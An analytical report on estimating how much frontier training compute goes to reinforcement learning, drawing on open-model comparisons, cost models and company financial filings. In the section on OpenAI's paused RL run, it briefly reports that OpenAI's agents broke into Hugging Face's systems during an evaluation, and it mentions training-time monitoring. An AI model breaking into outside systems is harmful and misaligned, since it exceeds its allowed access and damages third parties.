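Another approach starts from an open model with similar benchmark scores. The outsider takes the number of tokens in its RL run and assumes that the closed model needed the same number. With the usual 8 operations per parameter and token,

RL FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters of the closed model × RL tokens of the open model

Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 in this way as a possible baseline for o1. The table applies the method to a hypothetical closed model with 100 billion active parameters, using several open models that scored well on reasoning tests:

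| Open model | RL tokens | RL compute for the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, early outside estimate | 2.1 trillion | 1.7e24 FLOP |
| R1-Zero, with DeepSeek's published batch | 21–53 billion | 1.7e22 to 4.3e22 FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 38–74 billion (inferred from GPU-hours) | 3e22 to 6e22 FLOP |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.46 billion | 4e20 FLOP |

The first two rows describe the same run. An error in the open model's token count carries over in full to the estimate for the closed model, and here that error was a factor of 40 to 100.

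That error also undermines Epoch AI's argument that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which had passed 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI based this on estimates that two other models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had used more than 1e23 FLOP for RL. The R1 estimate has since fallen to about 1e22 FLOP, and the Llama-Nemotron Ultra estimate assumes a utilization typical of pretraining. The conclusion may still be right for o3, given OpenAI's tenfold multiplier, but these two estimates no longer give it much support.

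Phi-4-reasoning's figure is so low because the model was trained on outputs from o3-mini. Using it to estimate o1's RL compute would assume that OpenAI also had an existing reasoning model to train on, and no public one existed before o1. Epoch AI gave this reason for doubting that either Phi-4-reasoning or Llama-Nemotron Ultra is a good guide to the models that advanced the frontier.

Llama-Nemotron Ultra was also distilled from a teacher model, but its row is close to R1-Zero's because Nvidia did a lot of RL afterwards. So there is no standard correction for distillation. Multiplying every distilled model's RL compute by a hundred would fix the estimate from Phi-4-reasoning but make the one from Nvidia's model far too high.

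It isn't always clear which models are distilled. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax ran a campaign to extract more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They also mention a finding by Andon Labs, an evaluation company, that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on it because the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. If a model owes some of its ability to a teacher that its developer's report doesn't name, an estimate based on that model will be too low.

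Scaling by active parameters corrects only for the compute used per token. A larger model may solve hard tasks more often from the start and so need fewer attempts. A model trained on long programming tasks may need far more tokens than one trained on mathematics, even if both score the same on a mathematics test. If the open model came later, its developer could use methods that the closed model's developer had to discover.

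For a frontier model, these estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. They roughly indicate how much RL compute was enough to reach a certain score, but the closed developer could have used ten times as much, either because its methods were worse or because it wanted abilities that the test didn't measure.

### How long tenfold growth could last

RL is part of total training compute, so it can't grow faster than the total forever. Epoch AI used this constraint to estimate when the rapid growth of RL would have to end. The time until RL reaches the total is

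months = 12 × log10(total / RL) / (log10 of RL's yearly growth − log10 of the total's yearly growth)

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and total training compute grows fourfold a year, RL grows by 3 orders of magnitude a year and the total by 0.6, so RL gains 2.4 orders of magnitude a year on the total. If RL starts at 6e23 FLOP and the total at 1e26, the gap is 2.2 orders of magnitude and closes in about 11 months. If RL starts at 1e25 FLOP with the same total, the gap closes in five months.

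| Starting RL | Starting total | Time for RL to grow tenfold | Months until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6e23 | 1e26 | 4 months | 11 |
| 1e25 | 1e26 | 4 months | 5 |
| 6e23 | 1e26 | 3 months | 8 |
| 6e23 | 1e26 | 5 months | 15 |
| 6e23 | 1e26 | 7 months | 24 |
| 6e23 | 5e26 | 4 months | 15 |
| 1e22 | 1e26 | 4 months | 20 |

After 11 months, RL would account for all training compute, which is impossible if the model also needs pretraining. Tenfold growth must therefore have slowed by then at the latest. On the same assumptions, RL would reach a 50% share about six weeks earlier, after nine and a half months.

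The weakest input is the growth rate, which comes from a single pair of models. Epoch AI considered a range of three to five months per tenfold increase because o3 came out four months after o1. But OpenAI had released a first version of o1 in September 2024, seven months before o3. If the tenfold increase took seven months, the estimated time for RL to catch up more than doubles.

The growth rate of total training compute matters much less. Epoch AI has since estimated it at roughly fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. Using five instead of four delays the point at which RL compute catches up with the total by about two weeks. However, the total does not grow smoothly at every developer. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. If a developer keeps using a base model trained with 3e25 FLOP while the rest of the industry moves on, its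 RL compute will exceed its own pretraining compute long before it reaches the industry's largest total. RL compute that starts at 6e23 FLOP will pass 3e25 in less than seven months.

The calculation also assumes that developers have enough good tasks and that extra RL remains worth paying for. Epoch AI warned that the growth could stop early if either assumption fails.

Epoch AI concluded that frontier RL compute would probably converge with total training compute by 2026 if it was near Epoch's estimate for R1, 6e23 FLOP. DeepSeek's later disclosures made that estimate obsolete. If the projection instead starts from 1e22 FLOP in January 2025, RL compute catches up with the total in September 2026. The starting point for a model larger than R1 would be somewhere between those two figures. If the projection starts from o3's plausible range of 3e23 to 6e24 FLOP in April 2025, RL compute catches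 up between October 2025 and May 2026.

The later disclosures fit a date around 2026 fairly well but don't confirm it. xAI claimed parity for Grok 4 in July 2025, probably in chip time. DeepSeek reported only "exceeding 10%" for V3.2 that December. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that the laboratories were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL", which suggests they still had room to increase it. A month later, Cursor reported more compute for post-training than for pretraining.

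Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) cites Cursor's statement as a sign that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute "at frontier labs". This overreaches because Cursor's base model was fairly small and Epoch AI's calculation concerns RL compute reaching the industry's largest totals. OpenAI has not published a ratio that would settle the question for the largest developers.

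The growth rate of RL compute has almost certainly fallen. Four more tenfold increases after April 2025 would have taken even the lowest estimate for o3 from 3e23 to 3e27 FLOP by August 2026. At 15% utilization, a run of that size would occupy nearly 4 million H100s for 60 days. Once RL compute catches up with overall training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. According to Epoch AI, spending on compute is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Compute can grow somewhat faster than spending because the price per FLOP is falling.

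### What prices and spending imply

Statements about spending can also put an upper limit on RL compute. When Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, he implied that they had not yet reached that level. Epoch AI used the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining to convert hundreds of millions of dollars into more than 1e26 FLOP. But if RL runs at a third of pretraining's speed, $200 million buys about 3e25 FLOP instead of 1e26, which makes the implied limit three times lower.

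The prices that developers charge customers give clues about speed. One conversion of Grok 4's chip time to FLOP relied on the gap between input and output prices. In the lecture for Patel, Pope noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more for requests of over 200,000 tokens. He took this to be roughly the length at which reading a request's stored intermediate results takes as long as the arithmetic. In his model, utilization falls to about half at twice that length. RL rollouts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Cursor's can, should lose utilization in the same way. But Google may have chosen the threshold for commercial reasons, and architectures that attend to only part of the text lose less. Prices also don't show how many RL tokens a developer generated.

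Pope tried to estimate the amounts themselves by asking how a developer would minimize its costs. Pretraining a smaller model for longer adds to the cost of pretraining but makes the model cheaper to serve and to use for RL. When one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest near the point where the two are equal. For example, the sum of x and 1/x, for positive x, is lowest when both equal 1. Pope conjectured that the same holds for pretraining, RL and serving, and that each should take about a third of the compute budget.

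He then wrote the costs of pretraining, RL and serving in terms of active parameters and tokens. He used the standard 6 operations per parameter for a pretraining token, 2 for a served token and 2 to 6 for an RL token, depending on how many rollouts reach a weight update. He guessed that generation runs at about 30% of pretraining's efficiency, which makes RL and served tokens more expensive. The parameter count cancels out because it appears in all three costs. After rounding, a served token costs about as much as a pretraining token, and an RL token costs about 1.5 times as much. Equal spending therefore implies similar token counts, with somewhat fewer for RL.

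Pope guessed that one model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months before a successor replaces it. That is about 260 trillion tokens, which he rounded to 200 trillion. Patel had heard that a frontier model was pretrained on 150 trillion, though he admitted that his source was poor. Pope was encouraged that the two figures were close. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, which is also a guess, 200 trillion tokens would be about a hundred times the 2 trillion given by the Chinchilla rule for getting the best model from a fixed pretraining budget.

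Pope gave only token counts, but his guesses also imply an amount of RL compute. Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 150 trillion tokens takes 9e25 FLOP. An RL token usually takes 8 operations per active parameter, 2 for generation and 6 for training. If generation runs at 30% of pretraining's speed and training runs at full speed, those 8 operations take as long as 12.7 pretraining operations (2 / 0.3 + 6), so one RL token costs as much as 2.1 pretraining tokens. Equal spending on RL and pretraining then gives 71 trillion RL tokens and 5.7e25 FLOP of RL compute, which is 0.63 times the pretraining compute, or 39% of the two combined.

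### Testing the equal-cost premise

Splitting compute equally between training and serving is the best choice only if increasing training compute by some factor lets a developer cut serving compute by the same factor without making the model worse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out this condition. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. If ten times more training would let it serve an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, it can use 10 units for each and cut the total from 101 to 20. Once the two are equal, further exchanges on these terms don't reduce the total.

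The best split between training and serving compute depends on how much of one can be traded for the other. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of serving compute, the developer should devote a fraction α/(α + β) of its compute to training. For example, if ten times the training compute reduces serving compute a hundredfold, two thirds should go to training. One side should get ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β also differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI considers this unlikely because known techniques tend to trade roughly one order of magnitude for another. But each technique works only over a limited range, and a developer that has exhausted them all could end up using far more compute for serving than for training.

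That analysis does not separate RL from pretraining, but the same reasoning can cover them if a model's performance rises steadily with the logarithm of each. If tenfold more RL improves the model as much as tenfold more pretraining, the two should cost the same. If tenfold more RL improves it as much as a hundredfold more pretraining, RL should get two thirds of their combined spending. If the reverse is true, RL should get one third. The premise therefore depends on the relative returns on RL and pretraining, which Pope said the laboratories knew but he did not. He also accepted Patel's alternative of half for serving and a quarter each for pretraining and RL, because the difference was small compared with the other uncertainties.

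Even if the returns are equal, developers may not have reached the best split between pretraining and RL. Given Epoch AI's account of the returns on post-training in late 2024, Pope's reasoning implies that developers should have moved quickly from 1% towards parity. The shift took longer, partly because RL needs many suitable tasks. Pope's guesses imply 71 trillion RL tokens, more than a thousand times what R1-Zero probably used. At 100,000 tokens per rollout and 16 rollouts per task, that many tokens would require about 44 million tasks. A shortage of tasks could therefore keep RL compute well below pretraining compute.

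Pope's two-month lifetime also fits RL better than pretraining. A developer that releases three models on one base pretrains once and runs RL three times. If total RL compute over the life of the base equaled pretraining compute, each release would get only a third as much RL as pretraining, unless each continued from the previous one's weights.

Company accounts are only a loose check, because they combine final runs with experiments. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025. That 60–40 split is close to Pope's two thirds and one third, but the match is a coincidence if most of the $4.1 billion went to experiments.

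Pope's argument is best taken as a reason to expect RL and pretraining compute to be within a factor of a few of each other once RL is mature. It can't show that any particular model has reached that point. Because it assumes equality, it would give a ratio near 1 even for a developer that did very little RL.

### OpenAI's paused RL run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI paused these runs for safety reasons, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation and its coming model Astra appeared to have dangerous hacking abilities.

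OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that for more than two weeks the company had held back certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. It had restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

These statements show that large RL runs at OpenAI are separate projects, which the company schedules, ranks by size and can stop individually while other training continues. The statements also show that RL for different versions overlaps. OpenAI was preparing RL for Astra's successors, and had apparently restarted it, before it released Astra. An outsider who measured the time from Astra's release to the next model's would miss the start of that run. The experimental runs compete for the same chips but don't necessarily contribute to any released model.

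A pause of 14 days out of 60 would also lower the limit for 100,000 H100s from 7.8e25 to 6.0e25 FLOP. Outsiders would know about the pause only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

The new monitoring, in which other software checks what the models do during training, would have the same effect. OpenAI estimates that it uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If generation takes three quarters of an RL run's chip time and the estimate refers to chip time, monitoring adds 15% to the run's chip hours. About 13% of the chips assigned to the run would then be used for monitoring rather than training.

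OpenAI gave no FLOP, chip count, duration or cost for the large run. It called the run the "largest planned", but this compares it only with other scheduled RL runs, so it may not have been larger than Astra's pretraining or even than every earlier RL run. It also isn't entirely clear how far the run had got. In August OpenAI described it as "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but in September OpenAI wrote of restarting a run that it had paused. Both statements probably refer to the same run. They are good evidence that OpenAI considered RL important enough to plan a very large run, but they don't narrow the range for its RL share.

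### The methods compared

The uncertainties in this table are rough judgements based on the worked examples.

| Method | Most uncertain input | Typical uncertainty | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates and cluster size | Share of the chips used for the run | A factor of 5 to 10 in the limit itself; the true value may be hundreds of times lower | Too high if other work shares the cluster; too low if runs overlap or use several clusters |
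| Scaling from an open model | Number of RL tokens the closed model needed | A factor of 10 to 100 | Usually too low for frontier models, especially if the open model is distilled |
| Growth ceiling | RL's growth rate and starting value | About a year in the date; gives no amount for any model | Too early if growth slows before the ceiling |
| Prices and spending statements | Link between price and cost; utilization | A factor of 3 to 10 | Too high if the conversion uses pretraining's utilization |
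| Pope's cost balance | Relative returns on RL and pretraining | A factor of 3 for mature RL, far more for early models | Towards parity, because the method assumes it |
| OpenAI's statements on paused runs | Size of the run | No amount given | None in FLOP; useful for correcting the dates in the first method |

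## What company accounts show about training budgets

Financial records cover everything a developer spends on computing, including experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Such figures are public for OpenAI and Anthropic. They show how small a final training run can be compared with the rest of the research budget, but they don't divide that budget between pretraining and RL.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

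Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running the models for users) and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had amortized the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and put research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute, about 74% of total compute spending.

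Epoch AI then estimated the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. It used this later window because a model comes out some time after its training. The table converts Epoch AI's ranges to dollars at $2 per H100-hour, assuming 40% utilization where the range is in FLOP:

| Models | Epoch AI's range | Cost of final runs |
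|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million H100-hours | $170–790 million |
| GPT-4o | 1e25–5e25 FLOP | $14–69 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1e24–1e25 FLOP | $1–14 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1e24–1e26 FLOP | $1–139 million |
| Reasoning models, o1-preview to o3-preview | 1–30% of their base models' compute | $0.2–25 million |
| Others, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $0.1–69 million |
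| Total | | $0.2–1.1 billion |

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so adding up all the high ends probably overstates the total. Even that sum, $1.1 billion, is only 22% of spending on R&D compute. At $3 an hour, the top of Epoch AI's price range, final runs would cost $1.7 billion, or about a third. The remaining $3.3 billion or more paid for experiments, failed runs and models that OpenAI had not yet released. In Epoch AI's reconstruction, this kind of work used most of OpenAI's compute, far more than final runs or serving.

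The spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI thinks the figures are about right, because OpenAI had around $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly lost heavily. The two-year amortization is a guess, but a longer period would raise research spending and make final runs an even smaller share of the total.

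The row for reasoning models is the only one that isolates something close to RL. Its high end, $25 million, is 0.5% of OpenAI's R&D compute. At 15% utilization instead of 40%, the same FLOP would cost $67 million, or 1.3%. But the 1–30% range is Epoch AI's assumption, so this row isn't independent evidence about o1 or o3. It shows that the RL in released models could have been a tiny part of OpenAI's spending in 2024 even if the company was already running many RL experiments.

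A projection put OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion. The audited accounts for that year are consistent with that figure but don't confirm it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites reporting by Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified, that OpenAI had total costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Those payments also had to cover serving, and perhaps things other than computing.

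If the projection was right, final runs may have become an even smaller share of the budget. GPT-5 plausibly took 3e25 FLOP of pretraining and 3e24 to 6e25 FLOP of RL. At 40% utilization for pretraining and 15% for RL, that would have cost roughly $50 million to $260 million, or 0.6% to 3% of $9 billion. OpenAI also trained other models that year, but the growth in its R&D spending clearly did not depend on a large final run for GPT-5.

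### Anthropic's IPO filing

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that an American company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware combined this total with other lines in the filing to estimate what Anthropic used the compute for:

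| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all workloads | $8.95 billion | 100% | Anthropic |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $2.38 billion | At most 27% | Anthropic; share by Tom's Hardware |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

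The last row is what remains after subtracting the two above it. It is a minimum because free access may have cost less than $640 million, and because some of the cost of revenue may not be for compute. For the first half of 2025, the same method gives $1.20 billion, about half of that period's compute spending. Spending on training, research and internal use therefore grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold.

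Earlier press reports put Anthropic's combined spending on training and serving in 2025 at $6.8 billion. That is fairly close to the prospectus figure of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

The division between serving and research is less certain than the total, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it assigns the cost of shared chips. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most chips in a large Amazon data centre ran Claude for users, but that in the evening Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day. If such a chip serves customers for 14 hours a day and trains for 10, dividing the rent by time would assign 42% of it to training. If Anthropic instead treats the evening hours as spare capacity on a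 chip it rented for its customers, it could assign almost none of the rent to training.

The $5.93 billion also includes compute for "internal use", which is neither training nor experiments in the usual sense. Anthropic's own staff use Claude heavily, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports the company's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The true figure for training and research alone could therefore be lower than $5.93 billion, even though that sum is a minimum for training, research and internal use together.

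The amended filing also shows why spending is a poor measure of how fast compute grows. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, and Tom's Hardware reports $2.08 of revenue per compute dollar, which implies compute spending of about $5.6 billion. On these figures, spending rose by nearly 80% in one quarter.

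Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which the company described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its long contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour, and the second quarter's bill included none of it, Anthropic's chip time rose by only about a third between the two quarters.

### Why the accounts give no RL share

Neither company's accounts separate pretraining from RL. Generating rollouts uses chips in much the same way as serving customers, but the accounts do not count it as inference spending. It presumably falls under R&D, together with pretraining, weight updates and all experiments.

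Knowing the RL share of a final run would not solve this. If the final run is a fraction f of R&D compute, the RL share of R&D is

RL share of R&D = f × (RL share of the final run) + (1 − f) × (RL share of everything else)

Take two hypothetical developers who each spend $5 billion on R&D compute, with $1 billion going to final runs:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| RL in final runs | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
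| Pretraining in final runs | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| RL in other R&D | $2.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Pretraining in other R&D | $1.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| RL share of final runs | 20% | 50% |
| RL share of R&D compute | 50% | 20% |

Developer A and Developer B would both report the same $5 billion, even if A were building many new RL tasks and testing which of them improve the model, while B had settled its RL methods and was preparing a much larger base model. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 were such a small part of its R&D compute that RL's share of those runs is little help in estimating its share of the total. If the final runs used 10% of R&D compute and RL was 5% of those runs, RL could still have been anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5% of R&D compute.

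Experiments could use more compute on either RL or pretraining. RL needs many trials of tasks and scoring methods, and many of these require a fairly capable model, whereas a developer can test some pretraining choices on very small networks. But a mistake in a pretraining run that occupies a whole cluster for months is very expensive, which justifies a lot of preparation. Pretraining a large model and then abandoning it would also add substantially to pretraining's share. The accounts don't show which of these effects is larger.

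Annual spending can also be a poor guide to RL's share of a model's training compute, because that training may span more than one year. If a developer pretrains a base model in one year and trains three reasoning models on it in the next, the second year's spending could be almost all RL, even if each of those models received far more pretraining than RL.

The accounts are more useful for judging what a developer could afford. At $2 per H100-hour and 15% utilization, $5.93 billion would buy about 1.6e27 FLOP of RL. This conversion is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and pays different prices for them. But even a tenth of that sum would pay for an RL run of 1.6e26 FLOP, about half the lower estimate for Grok 3's pretraining. So by 2026 Anthropic could afford RL spending on the scale that Amodei had described as the industry's aim, whether or not it used the money this way.

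### Scale AI's workload

Compute bills also leave out most of the work of preparing RL tasks. Developers buy much of this work from companies such as Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. In February 2026 Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and RL environments, said that "more than half of the training work we do involves reinforcement learning". He added that the share had probably been less than a quarter six months earlier. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, took this as a sign that training in general was shifting to RL.

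If Rane's figures are right, the ratio of Scale's RL work to its other work at least tripled, from below one third to above one. This rapid shift fits the other evidence that developers wanted many more RL tasks. But Rane did not say whether he was counting projects, revenue or working hours, and a project that "involves" RL may also include other kinds of training.

The figure does not measure compute, whatever its unit. Scale's RL work consists largely of building environments in which a model can practise. For a model learning to use banking websites, Scale's staff have to reproduce nearly every step a user might take. The developer then decides how much to use the environment. Running a million rollouts instead of a hundred requires no extra work from Scale, but it takes 10,000 times as much compute if the rollouts are equally long.

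Pretraining, by contrast, takes enormous amounts of compute but uses mostly existing text, so it creates little work for a company like Scale. RL could therefore make up most of Scale's workload while pretraining still took most of its customers' compute. Llama 2 was an extreme case, because collecting the human comparisons behind its reward models probably cost far more than the RL that used them. A supplier that only collected those comparisons could truthfully have said in 2023 that all its training work involved RL.

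Rane also told Kantrowitz that RL needs "much more compute than previous training paradigms", because each attempt at a task takes many calculations. He gave no amounts, and his company sells RL environments. Scale's orders are not enough evidence for Kantrowitz's further suggestion that traditional training had hit some limits. OpenAI's loss figures suggest its base models began to improve faster in the same month.

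The growth in Scale's RL work may also have a different explanation. Rane said that skills learned through RL carry over to unfamiliar situations only to a limited extent. A developer that wants a model to handle both accounting and ticket booking may therefore need a separate environment for each. Scale's workload would then grow with the number of activities its customers want to cover, even if they spread the same total RL compute across more tasks.

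## How the choice of what to count changes the RL share

Even an AI company, which has complete records of its own training, would have to decide what counts as RL before it could report a share. Some parts of a training run combine the methods of pretraining and RL, and others involve models that the developer never releases. Two careful accountants could therefore report very different shares from the same records.

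### One run in eight entries

The hypothetical developer of the earlier calculations pretrained a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose it now does more after pretraining and uses several other models along the way:

| Item | Tokens × operations × parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion × 6 × 50 billion | 3.0e24 |
| Mid-training on worked solutions and code | 1 trillion × 6 × 50 billion | 3.0e23 |
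| Ordinary text mixed into the RL updates | 0.5 trillion × 6 × 50 billion | 1.5e23 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 trillion × 2 × 50 billion | 2.0e23 |
| Updates on the half of the rollouts it keeps | 1 trillion × 6 × 50 billion | 3.0e23 |
| Grader that reads every rollout | 2 trillion × 2 × 50 billion | 2.0e23 |
| Larger model that writes a tenth of the pretraining text | 1 trillion × 2 × 300 billion | 6.0e23 |
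| RL for three specialist models | 3 × 5.0e23 FLOP | 1.5e24 |

The specialists start from the same base model, and each learns one subject by RL. The final model then learns from their solutions, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. This step takes so little compute that the table leaves it out.

In a plain count, the first five rows are the final training run, and the rollouts and their updates are RL. RL's share is then 5.0e23 / 3.95e24, or 13%. Each figure below comes from changing only one decision in the plain count.

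### Mid-training on reasoning data

The plain count groups mid-training with pretraining because the two share a training objective, although mid-training's purpose is closer to RL's. Counting it with RL, as "reasoning training" in a loose sense, raises the RL share from 13% to 20%. Excluding it from the total gives 14%.

Whether continued pretraining is counted together with RL matters much more for a model like MiniMax-M1. Its continued pretraining took about 2.1e24 FLOP and its RL perhaps 1.4e23. If the original pretraining also took 2.1e24 FLOP, MiniMax could have reported that 52% of the compute came after the original pretraining, although RL's share would be 3%. Cursor's 85% figure for Composer 2.5 also combines continued pretraining and RL.

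### RL and next-token training in the same stage

RL can also happen during pretraining. In one approach, the model writes a short piece of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document, and the algorithm rewards reasoning that makes the true token more likely. Suppose the invented developer did this at a billion places in its corpus, or one token in 10,000, with 16 attempts of 100 tokens at each. The model would generate 1.6 trillion tokens, which would take 6.4e23 FLOP at 8 operations per parameter per token, more than the later RL stage. The developer would report an RL share of 11% if it labeled compute by stage, which counts this work as pretraining, and 25% if it labeled compute by method.

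Conversely, the RL stage can include next-token training, which probably took about 85% of that stage's compute for InstructGPT. The invented developer does less of it. Counting its 1.5e23 FLOP of training on ordinary text as RL raises the RL share from 13% to 16%.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* goes further and removes the stages from the training software. Its method rests on a loss function that fits every kind of data:

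loss = −(1 / T) × sum over tokens of w × log(probability of the token)

T is the number of tokens in the batch, excluding prompts, and w is the weight of each token. Tokens of ordinary text have a weight of 1. In a fine-tuning example, prompt tokens have a weight of 0 and answer tokens have a weight of 1.

In RL, the model generates several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Wrong answers get a weight of 0. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of answers that were correct, so if 4 of 16 are correct, each of the 4 gets a weight of 4. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, with the same formula that pretraining uses to make a web page more likely. Without the division by the success rate, an easy problem with 12 correct answers would have three times the influence of a harder one with 4.

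A generator adds new answers to a shared store that also holds ordinary text, and the trainer draws on both kinds of data. The researchers choose the proportions, which can change during training. Conventional training is the special case where the trainer uses one source at a time.

The researchers tested this on a model with 124 million parameters and a set of logic puzzles. In some runs they mixed mid-training data into the last part of pretraining and then into RL, and in others they kept mid-training as a separate stage. The best mixed runs finished with higher accuracy than the best staged runs, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before RL, the mixed models also predicted general text about as well as a model that had only been pretrained, while separate mid-training had made the staged models noticeably worse at this.

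However, staged training was more accurate than mixing at intermediate compute budgets. In a second set of tests, with a 760-million-parameter model, adding up to 5% of mid-training text during mathematical RL left mathematical accuracy roughly unchanged and lowered accuracy on code. The researchers describe the scale as small, and their results give developers a reason to try mixing but aren't evidence that any frontier developer trains this way.

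If developers adopt such methods, nobody will be able to report compute by stage. Developers could still easily report it by source, because they need to track each token's source to maintain the chosen proportions. In a batch of 5% ordinary text and 95% rollouts, the text accounts for about 4% of the compute, including the compute used to generate the rollouts.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the line between training phases, but he argues that one can still distinguish creating a model's underlying abilities from drawing them out later. Under this division by purpose, RL during pretraining might count as pretraining. The division would be hard to audit, since two developers could run the same code for different purposes.

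### Discarded rollouts and graders

The invented developer discards half its rollouts before the update. Excluding the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts lowers the RL share from 13% to 10%, and excluding all generation compute lowers it to 8%.

There is a strong case for counting every rollout, because the developer can't know which ones will be useful before the model has written them. An updates-only count would also miss a larger share of RL compute as tasks get harder. If the trainer skips wrong answers entirely, generation takes 2 operations per parameter for each generated token whatever the success rate, while updates take an average of 1.5 at a 25% success rate and 0.3 at 5%. A developer who moved from the easier tasks to the harder ones and generated the same number of tokens would report a fifth as much RL compute, although the total had fallen by only a third.

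Graders, the language models that score rollouts when no program can, raise a similar problem. Adding the invented grader's 2.0e23 FLOP raises the RL share from 13% to 17%. Wilhelm and Kao argue that this makes a single total for RL compute underspecified. Two developers with the same total may have used it differently, one for more attempts and the other for better judgements.

Training the grader is a separate item and can be the larger one. Including the reward models' training would more than triple the RL compute in the earlier estimate for Llama 2.

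### Data and teachers from other models

In the hypothetical run, the larger model generates a trillion tokens of pretraining text. Generating the text takes twice as much compute as training the smaller model on it, because the larger model has six times as many parameters. Counting the generation compute as pretraining lowers the RL share from 13% to 11%.

Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should also include the compute used to train the larger model. If that training took 3e25 FLOP, all of it pretraining, including it would lower the smaller model's RL share to 1.4%. Counting all of it seems excessive because the larger model is also used to serve customers and generate data for other projects, but any fraction the developer chose would be somewhat arbitrary.

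Counting a teacher that has been through RL raises the share instead. The three specialists used 1.5e24 FLOP of RL, three times as much as the final model, and including it raises the share from 13% to 37%. The specialists add no pretraining because they share the final model's base. A teacher from another company would add its own pretraining, and the combined share would move towards the teacher's. If that teacher used 1e25 FLOP for pretraining and 1e25 for RL, the combined share would be 44%.

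The line between RL and learning from a teacher is less sharp than these examples suggest. The formula in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* works with correct answers from any generator. If the current model generated them, this is ordinary RL. If a copy from a few updates ago did, most researchers would still call it RL. If last year's model did, it looks like fine-tuning on recycled data, and if a competitor's model did, it is distillation. The update is calculated the same way in all four cases. A workable rule is to call it RL only when the model in training, or a recent copy, generates the answers during the run, but the rule needs a numerical cutoff for "recent".

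Developers can also reuse old rollouts in pretraining. Suppose the invented developer builds a successor with the same size and budget, and replaces a trillion tokens of its pretraining text with rollouts from the first model's RL. Training on those tokens is next-token prediction, so classifying compute by method leaves the successor's RL share at 13%, while counting that training as RL raises it to 20%. Generating the rollouts took 1.0e23 FLOP, which is already included in the first model's RL compute. If the developer also lists it as synthetic data generation for the successor, adding the two models' compute together would count it twice.

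### One base, several releases

Suppose the invented developer releases three models built on one base, each with its own mid-training and RL. Counting all the pretraining toward each release leaves the RL share at 13%. Dividing the pretraining equally among the three releases raises the share to 26%. Counting only each release's mid-training and RL raises it to 53%.

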